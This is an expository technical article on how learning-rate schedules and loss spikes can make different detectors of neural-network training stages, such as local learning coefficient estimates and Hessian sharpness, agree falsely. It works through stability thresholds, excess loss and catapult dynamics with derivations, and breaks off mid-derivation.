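# Learning-rate schedules and loss spikes as confounders in detecting training stages

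## Stage boundaries, the detectors that find them, and optimizer events

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, in thousands or millions of small steps. Each step is meant to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. Researchers who want to know when a network acquires its abilities often divide this process into stages. They track some statistic of the network and mark a boundary where its trend suddenly changes. The learning rate, which scales the size of the steps, usually changes during training too, on a schedule that engineers set before the run.

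Suppose a training run lasts 100,000 steps and the learning rate begins to fall at step 80,000. Someone plots four statistics: the loss, the curvature of the loss around the current weights, a measure of how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss, and the path that the network's outputs trace. All four curves bend at step 80,000, so four methods give the same date for the start of a new stage. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learning rate affects all four statistics. The network may have started to compute something new at step 80,000, or it may have gone on computing the same thing while the smaller steps alone bent the curves.

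A *stage boundary* is a training step at which someone claims the network changes how it computes or behaves. A *detector* is a statistic computed over training, plus a rule for identifying stage boundaries from its curve. Applying different rules to the same curve can give different boundaries. A *schedule event* is a planned change in the learning rate, such as the end of an initial rise or the start of a final decline. A *loss spike* is an unplanned, sudden rise in training loss followed by full or partial recovery. An *optimizer event* is either a schedule event or a loss spike.

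Most detectors work on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at chosen steps. The detector computes one number or a short list of numbers from each checkpoint and tracks them as a curve over training.

### The local learning coefficient

The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights. It is degenerate around a minimum if the weights can move some distance in many directions without raising the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this degeneracy around a given set of weights, and a lower value means more degeneracy. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings can give the same function, as happens in neural networks.

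*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the local learning coefficient (LLC) in terms of volume. Within a small ball around a minimum of the loss, the definition considers every setting of the weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume of this set shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC.

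For a loss of w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc with an area proportional to the tolerance ε, so λ is 1 and halving the tolerance halves the area. For a loss of w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and halving the tolerance still leaves about 84 percent of the area. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region after halving an already small tolerance.

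The exact LLC, λ, does not measure curvature. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which divides the training of small transformers into stages, gives the example of a bowl with loss aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃². Its λ is 3/2 for any positive a, b and c, because each quadratic direction contributes 1/2, however steep it is. A direction in which the loss grows with the fourth power contributes 1/4, and a direction that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing.

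Nobody can compute the exact LLC of a realistic network from the definition, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near a checkpoint w*:

λ̂(w*) = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of data points. The difference, and therefore the estimate, is small if nearby weights do almost as well as the checkpoint and large if small displacements raise the loss a lot.

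The samples come from a probability distribution proportional to exp(−nβℓ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where ℓ(w) is the loss at w and w* is the checkpoint. A higher inverse temperature β keeps the samples closer to the bottom of the loss valley. The localization strength γ penalises distance from the checkpoint. If γ is too small, the samples can move into a different, deeper valley, and the estimate then no longer describes the checkpoint.

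The usual sampling method is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts at the checkpoint and updates the weights many times. Each update moves the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a random batch of data, pulls them slightly back towards the checkpoint, and adds random noise. The analyst chooses the sampler's step size separately from the learning rate used in training.

A simple case shows why the formula multiplies by nβ. Suppose the loss is a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, and ignore the pull towards the checkpoint. Samples spread less in steep directions than in shallow ones, which exactly offsets the difference in steepness, so each direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ). The total increase is d/(2nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives d/2, the correct LLC of the bowl. With the pull included, the offset is no longer exact. If a direction is so shallow that the pull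 confines the samples more tightly than the loss does, that direction's estimated contribution falls below the true value of 1/2.

The standard choice of β is 1/log n. For large datasets, this forces the sampler to take very small steps, so Hoogland and colleagues replaced nβ with m/log m, where m is the sampler's batch size. For their language model, m was 100, so nβ was about 21.7, and an increase of 0.1 in the average sampled loss would add about 2.2 to the estimate. They ran 20 separate chains of 200 updates at each checkpoint of that model. They also reset the random seed before every estimate so that the same batches and noise were used for all checkpoints, which makes the curve over training smoother.

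The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely at one. Away from a minimum, the samples can move to points with lower loss than the checkpoint, which would lower the estimate or even make it negative. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training if γ is large enough, but they leave the theoretical explanation open. In the first version of their paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge more directly that the method goes beyond what the theory justifies. The plotted curve is best read as an empirical statistic with a theoretical motivation.

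#### From the LLC curve to boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues place a boundary wherever the LLC curve levels off. The idea comes from Bayesian inference, where the probable weights can cluster around one minimum and then shift rapidly to another as data accumulate. By analogy, they treat a plateau in the LLC as a pause between two periods of change.

They first fit a smooth curve through the noisy estimates with a Gaussian process. They then compute its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. Finally, they mark the checkpoints where the slope is zero or close to it. The slope crosses zero at a peak or a trough, so these are easy to locate. A rising curve that pauses and then rises again may never reach a slope of exactly zero, so the rule includes a tolerance. Among neighbouring checkpoints, they mark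 only the one whose slope is closest to zero, since otherwise a single pause would produce several adjacent boundaries.

Hoogland and colleagues state that the result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, whether time is ordinary or logarithmic, and the tolerance. Once an analyst has made these choices, the procedure requires no further judgment.

The choice of time axis affects which parts of a curve count as plateaus. The slope against log time equals the slope against ordinary time multiplied by the step number, so the peaks and troughs of a smooth curve fall at the same steps on either axis, but near-plateaus do not. For example, if the LLC rises by one unit every 10,000 steps, its slope on the logarithmic axis is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 10 at step 100,000. With a tolerance of 1, the same rate of growth would count as flat early in training and as steep later.

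Checkpoint spacing depends partly on compute. Training the two-layer language model took about 6 hours on one GPU, while estimating the LLC across its checkpoints took about 200. For a second network, trained on regression problems for 500,000 steps, Hoogland and colleagues saved 190 checkpoints, some spaced evenly and some logarithmically. Late in that run, the checkpoints are up to about 5,000 steps apart, which is too far to date a short disturbance precisely.

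The plateau rule does not take the learning rate into account, so anything that makes the estimated LLC level off or reverse direction can produce a boundary.

### Hessian statistics

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for every pair of weights. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue, called the *sharpness*, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Both can be computed from a checkpoint and a batch of data.

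Software can work with the Hessian without storing the full matrix, which has about 2.7 billion entries even for the 51,717-weight regression network of Hoogland and colleagues. It multiplies the Hessian by vectors instead, and each product takes only a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary gradient. To find the sharpness, a program repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian until the vector lines up with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. To estimate the trace, it multiplies the Hessian by random vectors with entries of +1 and −1, takes the inner product of each result with its original vector, and averages these inner products.

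Curvature statistics and the exact LLC each depend on properties of the loss landscape that don't affect the other. For a loss of aw², doubling a doubles the curvature but leaves the LLC at 1/2. A loss of w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, as does a direction with no effect on the loss, but the LLC differs between the two cases. A bend in both curves at the same step might therefore seem to be evidence from two separate kinds of measurement.

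There is no standard rule for turning Hessian curves into stage boundaries. An analyst can look for jumps or turning points in the sharpness or the trace, or apply the plateau rule to either. Hoogland and colleagues computed both statistics over batches of 1,024 samples and compared the curves with the boundaries they had drawn from the LLC.

### Loss changepoints

A *loss changepoint* is a training step at which a statistical test finds that the level or slope of the loss curve changed. The test takes the loss curve as input and returns a list of steps. Of the detectors, this one requires the least extra work because training software already records the loss.

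A simple version of the test fits one straight line to a stretch of the curve and computes the squared error. It then tries each step as a split point, fits a separate line to each side, and finds the split that reduces the error most. If the reduction exceeds a threshold, the test marks a changepoint there and repeats the search on each side. A change of level appears as a gap between the two lines, and a change of slope as a corner.

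Setting the threshold requires an estimate of how noisy the loss normally is. If the threshold is too low, the detector reports chance fluctuations as changepoints, and if it is too high, the detector misses gradual changes. Loss curves also usually fall steeply at first and then flatten, so without a correction, a test that fits straight lines will report corners along a perfectly smooth curve. Taking logarithms of the loss and the step number can reduce this problem, as can subtracting a fitted smooth trend before the test, but the choice of correction can also move the detected boundaries.

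### Output trajectories

A network's weights can change a great deal while its behaviour hardly changes, so another detector tracks the outputs directly. The analyst runs every checkpoint on the same fixed set of inputs and combines each checkpoint's outputs into one long list of numbers, which is a point in a high-dimensional space. The points from successive checkpoints form a path called the *output trajectory*.

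The analyst applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The path can then be plotted using only the first few directions. In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues kept three and called the method *essential dynamics*, a name from the study of how proteins move.

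Hoogland and colleagues looked for two geometric features in the smoothed path. At a cusp, the path stops and can leave in a sharply different direction. At a vertex, it briefly bends as if circling a fixed point. Each pair of the three components gives a two-dimensional view of the path, and a feature in only one view could be an effect of smoothing. They therefore treated a step as meaningful only when every view had a cusp or a vertex there and the centres of the circles fitted one common point in the three-dimensional space. They called this combination a *form*.

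Other analysts could use a looser rule, such as marking a boundary at every step where one principal component reaches a peak or a trough. This rule risks marking false boundaries, because PCA is known to produce smooth curves with turning points even from a random walk.

### Learning-rate schedules and loss spikes

A schedule assigns a learning rate to every step of the run. Practitioners vary the rate because a high rate at the very start can make training unstable, and a high rate at the end keeps the weights bouncing around a minimum instead of settling. The table lists the common schedules and the events each one introduces. In the formula for the cosine schedule, t is the step number and T is the length of the decay.

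| Schedule | Course of the learning rate | Schedule events |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | One value throughout | None |
| Linear warmup | A rise in equal increments from near zero to a peak, after which another schedule takes over | End of warmup |
| Step decay | Constant stretches, with a division by a fixed factor (often 10) between them | Each drop |
| Cosine | A fall from the peak to a minimum along half a cosine wave: min + ½(peak − min)(1 + cos(πt/T)) | A gradual decline with no sharp corner |
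| Warmup-stable-decay | A short rise, a long constant stretch, then a decline near the end | End of warmup, start of decay |
| One-cycle | One rise to a peak, then a decline for the rest of the run | The peak |

Warmup usually precedes one of the other schedules, so a run "with a cosine schedule" often has a sharp corner in the learning rate near its beginning. Of Hoogland and colleagues' two networks, the language model had no scheduler and the regression network had a one-cycle schedule.

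A cosine schedule has no single step that an analyst could link to a suspicious boundary, but it does have a period of fastest change. On a linear time axis, the learning rate falls fastest halfway through the decay. If the decay starts at step zero, the fastest fall on a logarithmic axis comes about 65 percent of the way through. Anyone comparing a detector's boundaries with the schedule should therefore plot both on the same axis.

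Step size can vary even when the learning rate is constant, because optimizers such as Adam rescale each step using a running record of recent gradients. Loss spikes can also occur under any schedule, including a constant one. A run's configuration file does not record these spikes, so an analyst has to find them in the training log.

### Agreement between detectors and confounding

Every detector makes mistakes. Sampling noise can flatten the LLC curve, and a changepoint test can respond to a series of unusually difficult batches. If different detectors' mistakes had separate causes, two detectors would seldom err at the same step, and their agreement would point to a real change in the network. Hoogland and colleagues reason this way in the first version of their paper. They take the boundaries from the LLC and count a form in the output trajectory near the end of a stage as further evidence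 that the boundary is correct. They also test what the network can do before and after each boundary, which is more direct evidence of a change in its abilities than agreement between two general-purpose statistics.

A *confounder* is a common cause that makes two measurements change together although neither reflects the thing of interest. Two mains-powered clocks may show the same wrong time because one power cut stopped them both, and checking a third clock on the same supply would not reveal the error.

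A scheduled change in the learning rate can affect all four detectors at once, because the learning rate affects every weight update, and the loss, the Hessian, the LLC estimate and the outputs all depend on the weights. A loss spike can do the same, since it displaces the weights and may leave them in a different part of the loss landscape. Agreement among detectors is therefore weaker evidence of a new stage when it coincides with an optimizer event than when it occurs in a quiet part of the run. How much weaker depends on how often each detector responds to such events when the network has learned nothing new.

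Confounding weakens the evidence for a boundary but does not show that the boundary is false. The boundary may be an *optimizer artifact*, which an optimizer event produces without a lasting change in what the network computes. It may instead mark an *induced transition*, a lasting change in what the network computes that happens when it does because of an optimizer event. For instance, a network might be unable to settle into a new solution while its steps are large, then do so as soon as the learning rate falls. The new stage would be real, but its timing would depend on the schedule, and starting the decay 10,000 steps later could postpone it. The optimizer event and the boundary may also coincide by chance, in which case the network would have changed at that step under any schedule. The four curves could look much the same in all three cases.

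## How loss and curvature follow the learning rate through warmup and decay

The learning rate affects the loss and the sharpness in two ways. It limits how sharply the loss can curve before training becomes unstable, and it determines how far gradient noise scatters the weights around a minimum. Lowering the rate raises the limit on curvature and reduces the scatter, so the sharpness can rise while the loss falls, even if the network learns nothing new.

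### The stability threshold

Take a single weight w with loss ½hw². The curvature is h, the minimum lies at w = 0, and the slope at w is hw. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times the learning rate η, so every step multiplies the weight by the same factor:

next w = (1 − ηh) × w

The weight approaches the minimum if this factor lies between −1 and 1. For positive h, this requires h to be below 2/η, the *stability threshold*. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. At a curvature of 5, each step halves the weight. At 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side. At 21, the factor is −1.1, and the loss grows by 21 percent per step.

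A quadratic loss in many dimensions splits into separate problems of this kind, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. The direction with the highest curvature becomes unstable first, so stability depends on the sharpness rather than the average curvature. Dividing the learning rate by 10 multiplies the sharpness threshold by 10.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

The curvature of a neural network's loss changes as the weights move, unlike that of a quadratic. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) summarise the usual course at a constant learning rate. Sharpness falls early in training, then climbs to the stability threshold and oscillates around it. They credit Cohen and colleagues (2021) with naming the climb *progressive sharpening* and the oscillation the *edge of stability*.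 Training does not diverge at the threshold as it would on a quadratic, because overshooting moves the weights towards regions of lower curvature, sometimes with a visible loss spike.

The sharpness curve can therefore bend even when the learning rate is constant. Sharpness levels off when it reaches 2/η, and a plateau rule would mark a boundary there. At half the learning rate, the same network's sharpness could rise twice as high before levelling off, so the boundary would probably fall at a different step.

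The choice of curvature measure also affects how abrupt the change looks. Kalra and colleagues trained four-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, at a learning rate of 0.03, which puts the threshold at about 67. When every step used all 50,000 training images, the sharpness climbed gradually, but the *directional sharpness*, the curvature in the direction of the weight update, stayed nearly flat and then jumped to the threshold.

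For plain gradient descent, directional sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the square of the gradient's component along its eigenvector. It can therefore jump when the gradient lines up with an existing direction of high curvature. In one run, one measure thus rose slowly while another jumped. With smaller batches, both rose gradually.

### The threshold for Adam with weight decay

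Engineers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that includes weight decay. Adam replaces the current gradient with a moving average of recent gradients, whose memory depends on a setting called β₁. It then divides each weight's update by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. Weight decay, with strength γ, also shrinks every weight by a fraction ηγ at each step. Kalra and colleagues derived the threshold for this combination:

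largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2) = (2/η − γ) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

H is the Hessian, and P is a diagonal matrix of the numbers by which Adam divides each weight's update. The product on the left, called the *preconditioned Hessian*, describes the curvature after Adam's rescaling.

A short argument recovers the formula. Exactly at the threshold, the displacement from the minimum changes sign at every step without growing or shrinking, and so does the gradient. A moving average of numbers that alternate in sign keeps only (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) of their size. If λ is the preconditioned curvature, one step at the threshold gives

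−1 = 1 − ηγ − ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)

and solving for λ gives the formula. Kalra and colleagues prove it more fully, under the assumption that P changes slowly.

At the common setting β₁ = 0.9, the last factor is 19. The moving average cancels most of the oscillation, so training stays stable up to 19 times the preconditioned curvature it could tolerate without the average. At typical settings of η = 0.0003 and γ = 0.1, weight decay lowers the threshold by less than 0.002 percent.

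Adam's rescaling makes a plain Hessian curve harder to interpret. If every gradient halves while the learning rate stays the same, P roughly halves, and so does the highest plain sharpness at which training is stable. The plain sharpness of a network trained with Adam can therefore change while its preconditioned sharpness stays at the stability threshold.

### Measured sharpness across a schedule

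Kalra and colleagues tested the relation on GPT-style language models with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters. They trained the models with AdamW on educational web text, using about a million tokens per step, a warmup-stable-decay schedule and three learning rates. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup as the rising learning rate lowered the threshold, stayed near the threshold during the stable phase, and rose again during decay.

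Standard methods for finding the top Hessian eigenvalue take too much compute for much larger models, and they often do not work with the optimized software that trains such models. Kalra and colleagues therefore used *critical sharpness*, which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the optimizer's proposed update would raise the loss. Finding that rate usually takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. In the smaller models, critical sharpness followed the same course as the preconditioned sharpness, though it oscillated below the threshold because the update also moves the weights in directions of lower curvature.

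They applied this measure to public checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 7B. Its developers warmed up the learning rate for 2,000 steps and then lowered it on a cosine schedule during 4 trillion tokens of pre-training. A second stage of 50 billion tokens, called mid-training, used a more specialised data mix and a linear decay to zero. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start and then rose through both stages.

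Kalra and colleagues measured OLMo-2 with batches about 60 times smaller than those in its original training, which changes the threshold. They also lacked the optimizer's saved state, so they rebuilt its running averages over 100 steps with the weights frozen. Neither approximation is likely to create a rise that lasts through pre-training, but both make the absolute values hard to interpret. The two stages also differ in training data, and Kalra and colleagues measured each on its own data, so a change between the stages could come from the data as well as from the schedule.

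The same checkpoints show that an ability can improve suddenly while curvature changes gradually. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, jumped from 25 to 58 percent at a single checkpoint, 5 billion tokens into mid-training. The learning rate fell and the critical sharpness rose throughout that stage, so neither trend identifies the checkpoint where accuracy jumped.

#### Evidence that decay causes the rise

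A model's sharpness might have risen late in training under any schedule. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) looked for this rise in the checkpoints of five language models. As a proxy for sharpness, they measured how much a model's predictions changed when they added small random noise to its weights. On a 14-million-parameter model, for which they could also compute the top Hessian eigenvalue, the proxy closely tracked it.

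The proxy rose during training in all five models. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, the two with warmup-stable-decay schedules, the proxy stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once decay began. Rofin and colleagues think this timing suggests a causal connection, because the developers chose when decay would begin.

Their direct test did not reproduce the effect. They resumed training SmolLM3 from a checkpoint at step 3.8 million and ran it for another 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with the rate lowered to zero over the last 1,000 steps. The two sharpness curves were similar, and both may even have declined slightly. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the runs were too short or that switching to a different dataset disturbed them. They acknowledge that they "technically cannot claim causality".

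The threshold argument allows for a delay. Decaying the learning rate raises the limit on sharpness immediately, but sharpness then has to rise through further progressive sharpening. The derivation doesn't determine how fast this happens, and it could be slow after 3.8 million steps.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same peak learning rate, varied the schedule, and tracked the trace of the Hessian. One schedule kept the rate constant after warmup, and the others were warmup-stable-decay, cosine decay and linear decay.

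The trace rose steadily under the cosine and linear schedules, which lower the learning rate for most of the run. Under warmup-stable-decay, it rose during the late decay phase. Models trained with decay ended with a trace about two to three times as high as those trained without it. Because the rise came when each schedule lowered the learning rate, this comparison is much stronger evidence that decay raises the trace than checkpoints from unrelated models are.

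Decaying the learning rate to a tenth of its peak multiplies the threshold 2/η by 10, and decaying it to zero raises the threshold without bound. The trace rises only two- to threefold. Although the trace is not the same quantity as the sharpness, this suggests that the threshold limits how high curvature can go, but that curvature does not necessarily rise to that limit.

Decay can also change how a model responds to later training. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints from different points in pre-training, training each one further on a narrower dataset, and measured how much its internal representations changed. The change was about the same for all checkpoints from the constant phase but rose sharply for those from the decay phase. This rise could be mistaken for a new training stage, even though the decay-phase checkpoints may not compute anything differently before fine-tuning.

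### Early changes that the schedule does not set

Under a linear warmup, the stability threshold is ten times its final value when a tenth of the warmup is complete. It keeps falling until the learning rate peaks, then abruptly stops falling. If the sharpness is at the threshold by then, the sharpness curve also bends at that point.

Sharpness also falls early in training without warmup. In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) trained a 70-million-parameter language model at several constant learning rates and with two initialization schemes, using stochastic gradient descent with gradient clipping. They estimated curvature roughly by dividing the change in the gradient between successive steps by the distance the weights had moved.

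In every run, curvature fell and then rose. It began to rise at the same loss regardless of the learning rate or initial weights, after about 20 percent of the total reduction in loss. The learning rate affected when a run reached that loss, so the step at which curvature began to rise could differ between runs.

Alimisis and colleagues reproduce the turn in a network with just two weights, u and v, whose output for an input of 1 is uv. If the target is also 1, the loss is (1 − uv)². If the weights start equal and near zero, the sharpness is 2 − 2uv until the output reaches half the target, and 6uv − 2 afterwards. It falls from about 2 to 1, where the loss is 0.25, and then rises to 4 as the network fits the target. The calculation assumes infinitely small training steps, so a learning-rate schedule can't be causing the turn.

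Even if a turning point in early curvature falls near the end of warmup, it is therefore not necessarily an optimizer artifact, nor does it necessarily mark a change in how the network computes. The two-weight network multiplies its weights in the same way before and after the turn, and its output grows smoothly through it.

#### What a short warmup adds

A short warmup can also add a plateau and spikes to the curves. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 93 and 170 million parameters, cutting the warmup to 16 steps and using five peak learning rates from about 0.0005 to 0.008. The loss plateaued near the end of warmup in every setting, and higher peak rates produced higher spikes.

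In the quadratic model, a plateau can form below the stability threshold. Each step multiplies the loss by (1 − ηh)², which is close to 1 if h is just below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls by about 2 percent per step if the curvature is 19.9, compared with 75 percent if it is 15. The loss falls slowly near the threshold because each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum, almost as far away as before.

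Zhou and colleagues also found that the top Hessian eigenvalues started high and then dropped sharply, after which the same learning rate no longer risked making training unstable. The high learning rate may have caused some of this drop, since unstable steps can push training towards flatter regions. The runs of Alimisis and colleagues better separate the learning rate's effect from other causes, because the turn came at the same loss across different learning rates.

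Including step zero can add another turning point to the sharpness curve. In Zhou and colleagues' models, sharpness was very low at initialization and jumped after the first update, so they started their plots after that update. With step zero included, the curves would show a rise before the fall.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a longer warmup to prevent the plateaus and spikes. Over most of the range they tested, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate. It reached 1,024 steps at a peak rate of about 0.004, and doubling the rate again did not lengthen it. A changepoint test could mark the start and end of a plateau near step 16, but a longer warmup might remove both boundaries.

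### Excess loss

Training estimates each gradient from a random batch of data, and the noise in these estimates keeps the weights moving around a minimum. *Excess loss* is the part of the loss that comes from this movement. During decay, the loss can fall because excess loss shrinks, which is unrelated to curvature.

Take the one-dimensional quadratic again, and add noise with mean zero and variance s² to each gradient:

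next w = (1 − ηh) × w − η × noise

Each step multiplies the variance of w by (1 − ηh)² and adds η²s². After many steps, the shrinking and the new noise balance at a variance V:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s²

Solving for V gives ηs²/(h(2 − ηh)). The average loss above the minimum is ½hV, so

excess loss = ηs² / (2(2 − ηh))

The excess loss grows without bound as h approaches the stability threshold, 2/η, where the denominator reaches zero. Well below the threshold, the excess loss is close to ηs²/4, which is proportional to the learning rate and hardly depends on the curvature.

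As an illustration with invented numbers, let h and s² both be 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the excess loss is about 0.026. If the rate drops to 0.01, the excess loss eventually falls to about 0.0025. Each step multiplies the gap to this new level by (1 − 0.01)², so the time constant is about 50 steps. The excess loss is about 0.011 after 50 steps and 0.004 after 150. Neither the minimum nor the weight's average position changes.

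Shallower directions settle more slowly. With a curvature of 0.01, the excess loss before the cut is almost the same, but the time constant afterwards is about 5,000 steps. A network has directions of many curvatures, so a sudden cut should produce a steep drop and then a long, gentle decline. A changepoint test might mark both the cut and the end of the steep drop.

#### How much of the measured drop is noise

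The formula predicts that a larger batch reduces excess loss just as a lower learning rate does, because the noise variance s² is inversely proportional to batch size. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar prediction from their own theory. They divided the learning rate by 16 in some runs and multiplied the batch size by 16 at the same point in others. Validation loss, measured on text outside the training data, followed nearly the same curve in both cases, wherever in the run they made the change.

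Cutting the learning rate to a quarter and quadrupling the batch size gave nearly the same curve again, but cutting the rate alone did not. A larger batch leaves 2/η unchanged, so reduced noise, rather than a higher stability threshold, explains the shared drop. A scheduled increase in batch size can therefore change the shape of the loss curve as much as learning-rate decay.

A separate result shows how much of a loss curve the schedule can predict. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the loss L with the formula

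L = a × S^(−α) + b × M + L₀

Here S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, M is a quantity computed from the changes in the learning rate, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The formula was fitted to runs with a cosine schedule and used to predict the loss under warmup-stable-decay, and vice versa. For models with 50 to 500 million parameters, the average error was below 1 percent in both directions. The formula even reproduces the sharp drop in loss at the end of a warmup-stable-decay run, although it has no term for any particular ability.

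Even an error below 1 percent can be larger than the effect of a real transition on the loss. At a loss of 3, for instance, an error of 0.8 percent is 0.024. A new ability that affects only a small share of the training text could lower the loss by less than that.

In experiments by Yano and colleagues, decay also improved the model's predictions at the end of pre-training, but this did not carry over into better performance after fine-tuning. The 1-billion-parameter model without decay ended pre-training with a validation loss 0.071 higher than that of the best model with decay, and at 8 billion parameters the gap was 0.127. The models without decay scored 1.7 and 0.8 points lower, respectively, on standard tasks than the best models with decay. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher.

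### The river valley and the choice of basin

In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed the river-valley account of decay, which extends the idea of excess loss to a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along its floor. As Yano and colleagues summarise it, training at a constant learning rate explores along the valley floor, and decay brings the weights towards its centre. Large steps make the weights bounce between the sides while they gradually move downstream, and smaller steps let them settle near the river.

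On this account, the loss is the height of the river plus the excess loss from bouncing between the valley's sides. During the constant phase, the excess loss is large and roughly steady, which partly hides progress downstream. The drop at the start of decay reveals progress that the network had already made. A detector would date the change to the decay, even if the network had learned the relevant ability thousands of steps earlier.

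A valley with sides of fixed steepness explains why the loss falls but not why the curvature rises. The curvature rises only if the weights move into a narrower part of the landscape. The higher stability threshold allows this move, and lower noise may favour it. Zhou and colleagues trained models at a fixed learning rate with batch sizes from about 0.5 to 7.8 million tokens. Larger batches, which reduce gradient noise, led to deeper and narrower basins, so lower noise alone can increase curvature.

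Their theory describes training that can move between several minima. In the long run, the probability of finding the weights near a given minimum is proportional to exp(−F/τ), where

F = loss at the minimum + (τ/2) × log det H

The noise scale τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The term log det H is the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and it is larger for narrower basins. Training therefore favours wide basins when the noise scale is high and deep basins when it is low.

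For example, suppose there are two basins in one dimension, again with invented numbers. The narrow one has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and the wide one has a loss of 0.01 and a curvature of 1. At a noise scale of 0.01, the formula gives the narrow basin a probability of about 21 percent. If the learning rate falls by a factor of ten, the noise scale falls to 0.001 and the probability exceeds 99.9 percent. The theory also assumes a vanishingly small learning rate, and a real run may end long before the probabilities settle.

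The example still shows what an induced transition could look like, but only if networks in the two basins compute their outputs in different ways. If the networks compute them the same way, or if the weights only settle deeper into the basin they are already in, the same bends in loss and curvature are an optimizer artifact.

### Step decay and cosine decay

A step decay can make the loss and sharpness curves appear to change together. When the learning rate drops by a factor of ten, the excess loss begins to fall at the next step, and the stability threshold immediately becomes ten times higher. The loss curve can bend within a few dozen steps. The sharpness may respond more slowly, but a detector that uses widely spaced checkpoints could place both changes at the same checkpoint.

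A cosine decay spreads both effects over the run, but they change fastest at different times. The table shows values for a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak rate, assuming that the excess loss is proportional to the learning rate and settles quickly. All values are relative to the start of the decay and are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

| Share of the decay completed | Learning rate and excess loss | Stability threshold |
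|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 8.2 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10.0 |

Under a cosine schedule, the excess loss falls fastest halfway through the decay, while the threshold rises fastest about 88 percent of the way through. A cosine schedule is therefore less likely than a step decay to bend both curves sharply at once.

The drift can still move a boundary that has another cause. Suppose a statistic would peak at step 50,000 under a constant learning rate, and its curve near the peak is a parabola that is one unit below the peak at 5,000 steps to either side. If the schedule adds an upward drift of one unit per 10,000 steps, the peak moves 1,250 steps later. A broader peak would move further, and a strong enough drift could turn a near-plateau into a steady climb, causing the detector to miss the boundary.

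## Catapults and loss spikes

A *catapult* is a loss spike caused by sharpness above the stability threshold. It ends once overshooting has moved the weights to a region of lower curvature. The curvature can stay lower long after the loss has recovered, so a detector based on curvature may mark a stage boundary even if the network learned nothing.

Loss spikes also have other causes, such as Adam's running averages and rounding errors, and these leave different traces.

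### A catapult with two weights

A network with only two weights can produce a catapult. For an input of 1 and a target of 1, its output is w₁w₂, its error is r = w₁w₂ − 1, and its loss is ½r². Let k = w₁² + w₂². The minima form a valley along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. At each minimum, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 0 along the valley and k across it, so k is the sharpness there.

The slope of the loss is rw₂ with respect to w₁ and rw₁ with respect to w₂. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore gives

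new w₁ = w₁ − ηrw₂

new w₂ = w₂ − ηrw₁

Multiplying the two lines gives a new output of w₁w₂ − ηrk + η²r²w₁w₂. Subtracting 1 and writing w₁w₂ as 1 + r gives the new error:

new r = r(1 − ηk) + η²r²(1 + r)

Squaring the two lines and adding them gives the new k:

new k = k − 4ηr(1 + r) + η²r²k

Both formulas are exact. Near the valley floor, r is small and the η²r² term hardly matters, so each step multiplies the error by about 1 − ηk, as on a quadratic. If ηk is above 2, the error therefore changes sign and grows at every step.

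To see what the growing error does to the curvature, rewrite the second formula as

change in k = −4ηr − ηr²(4 − ηk)

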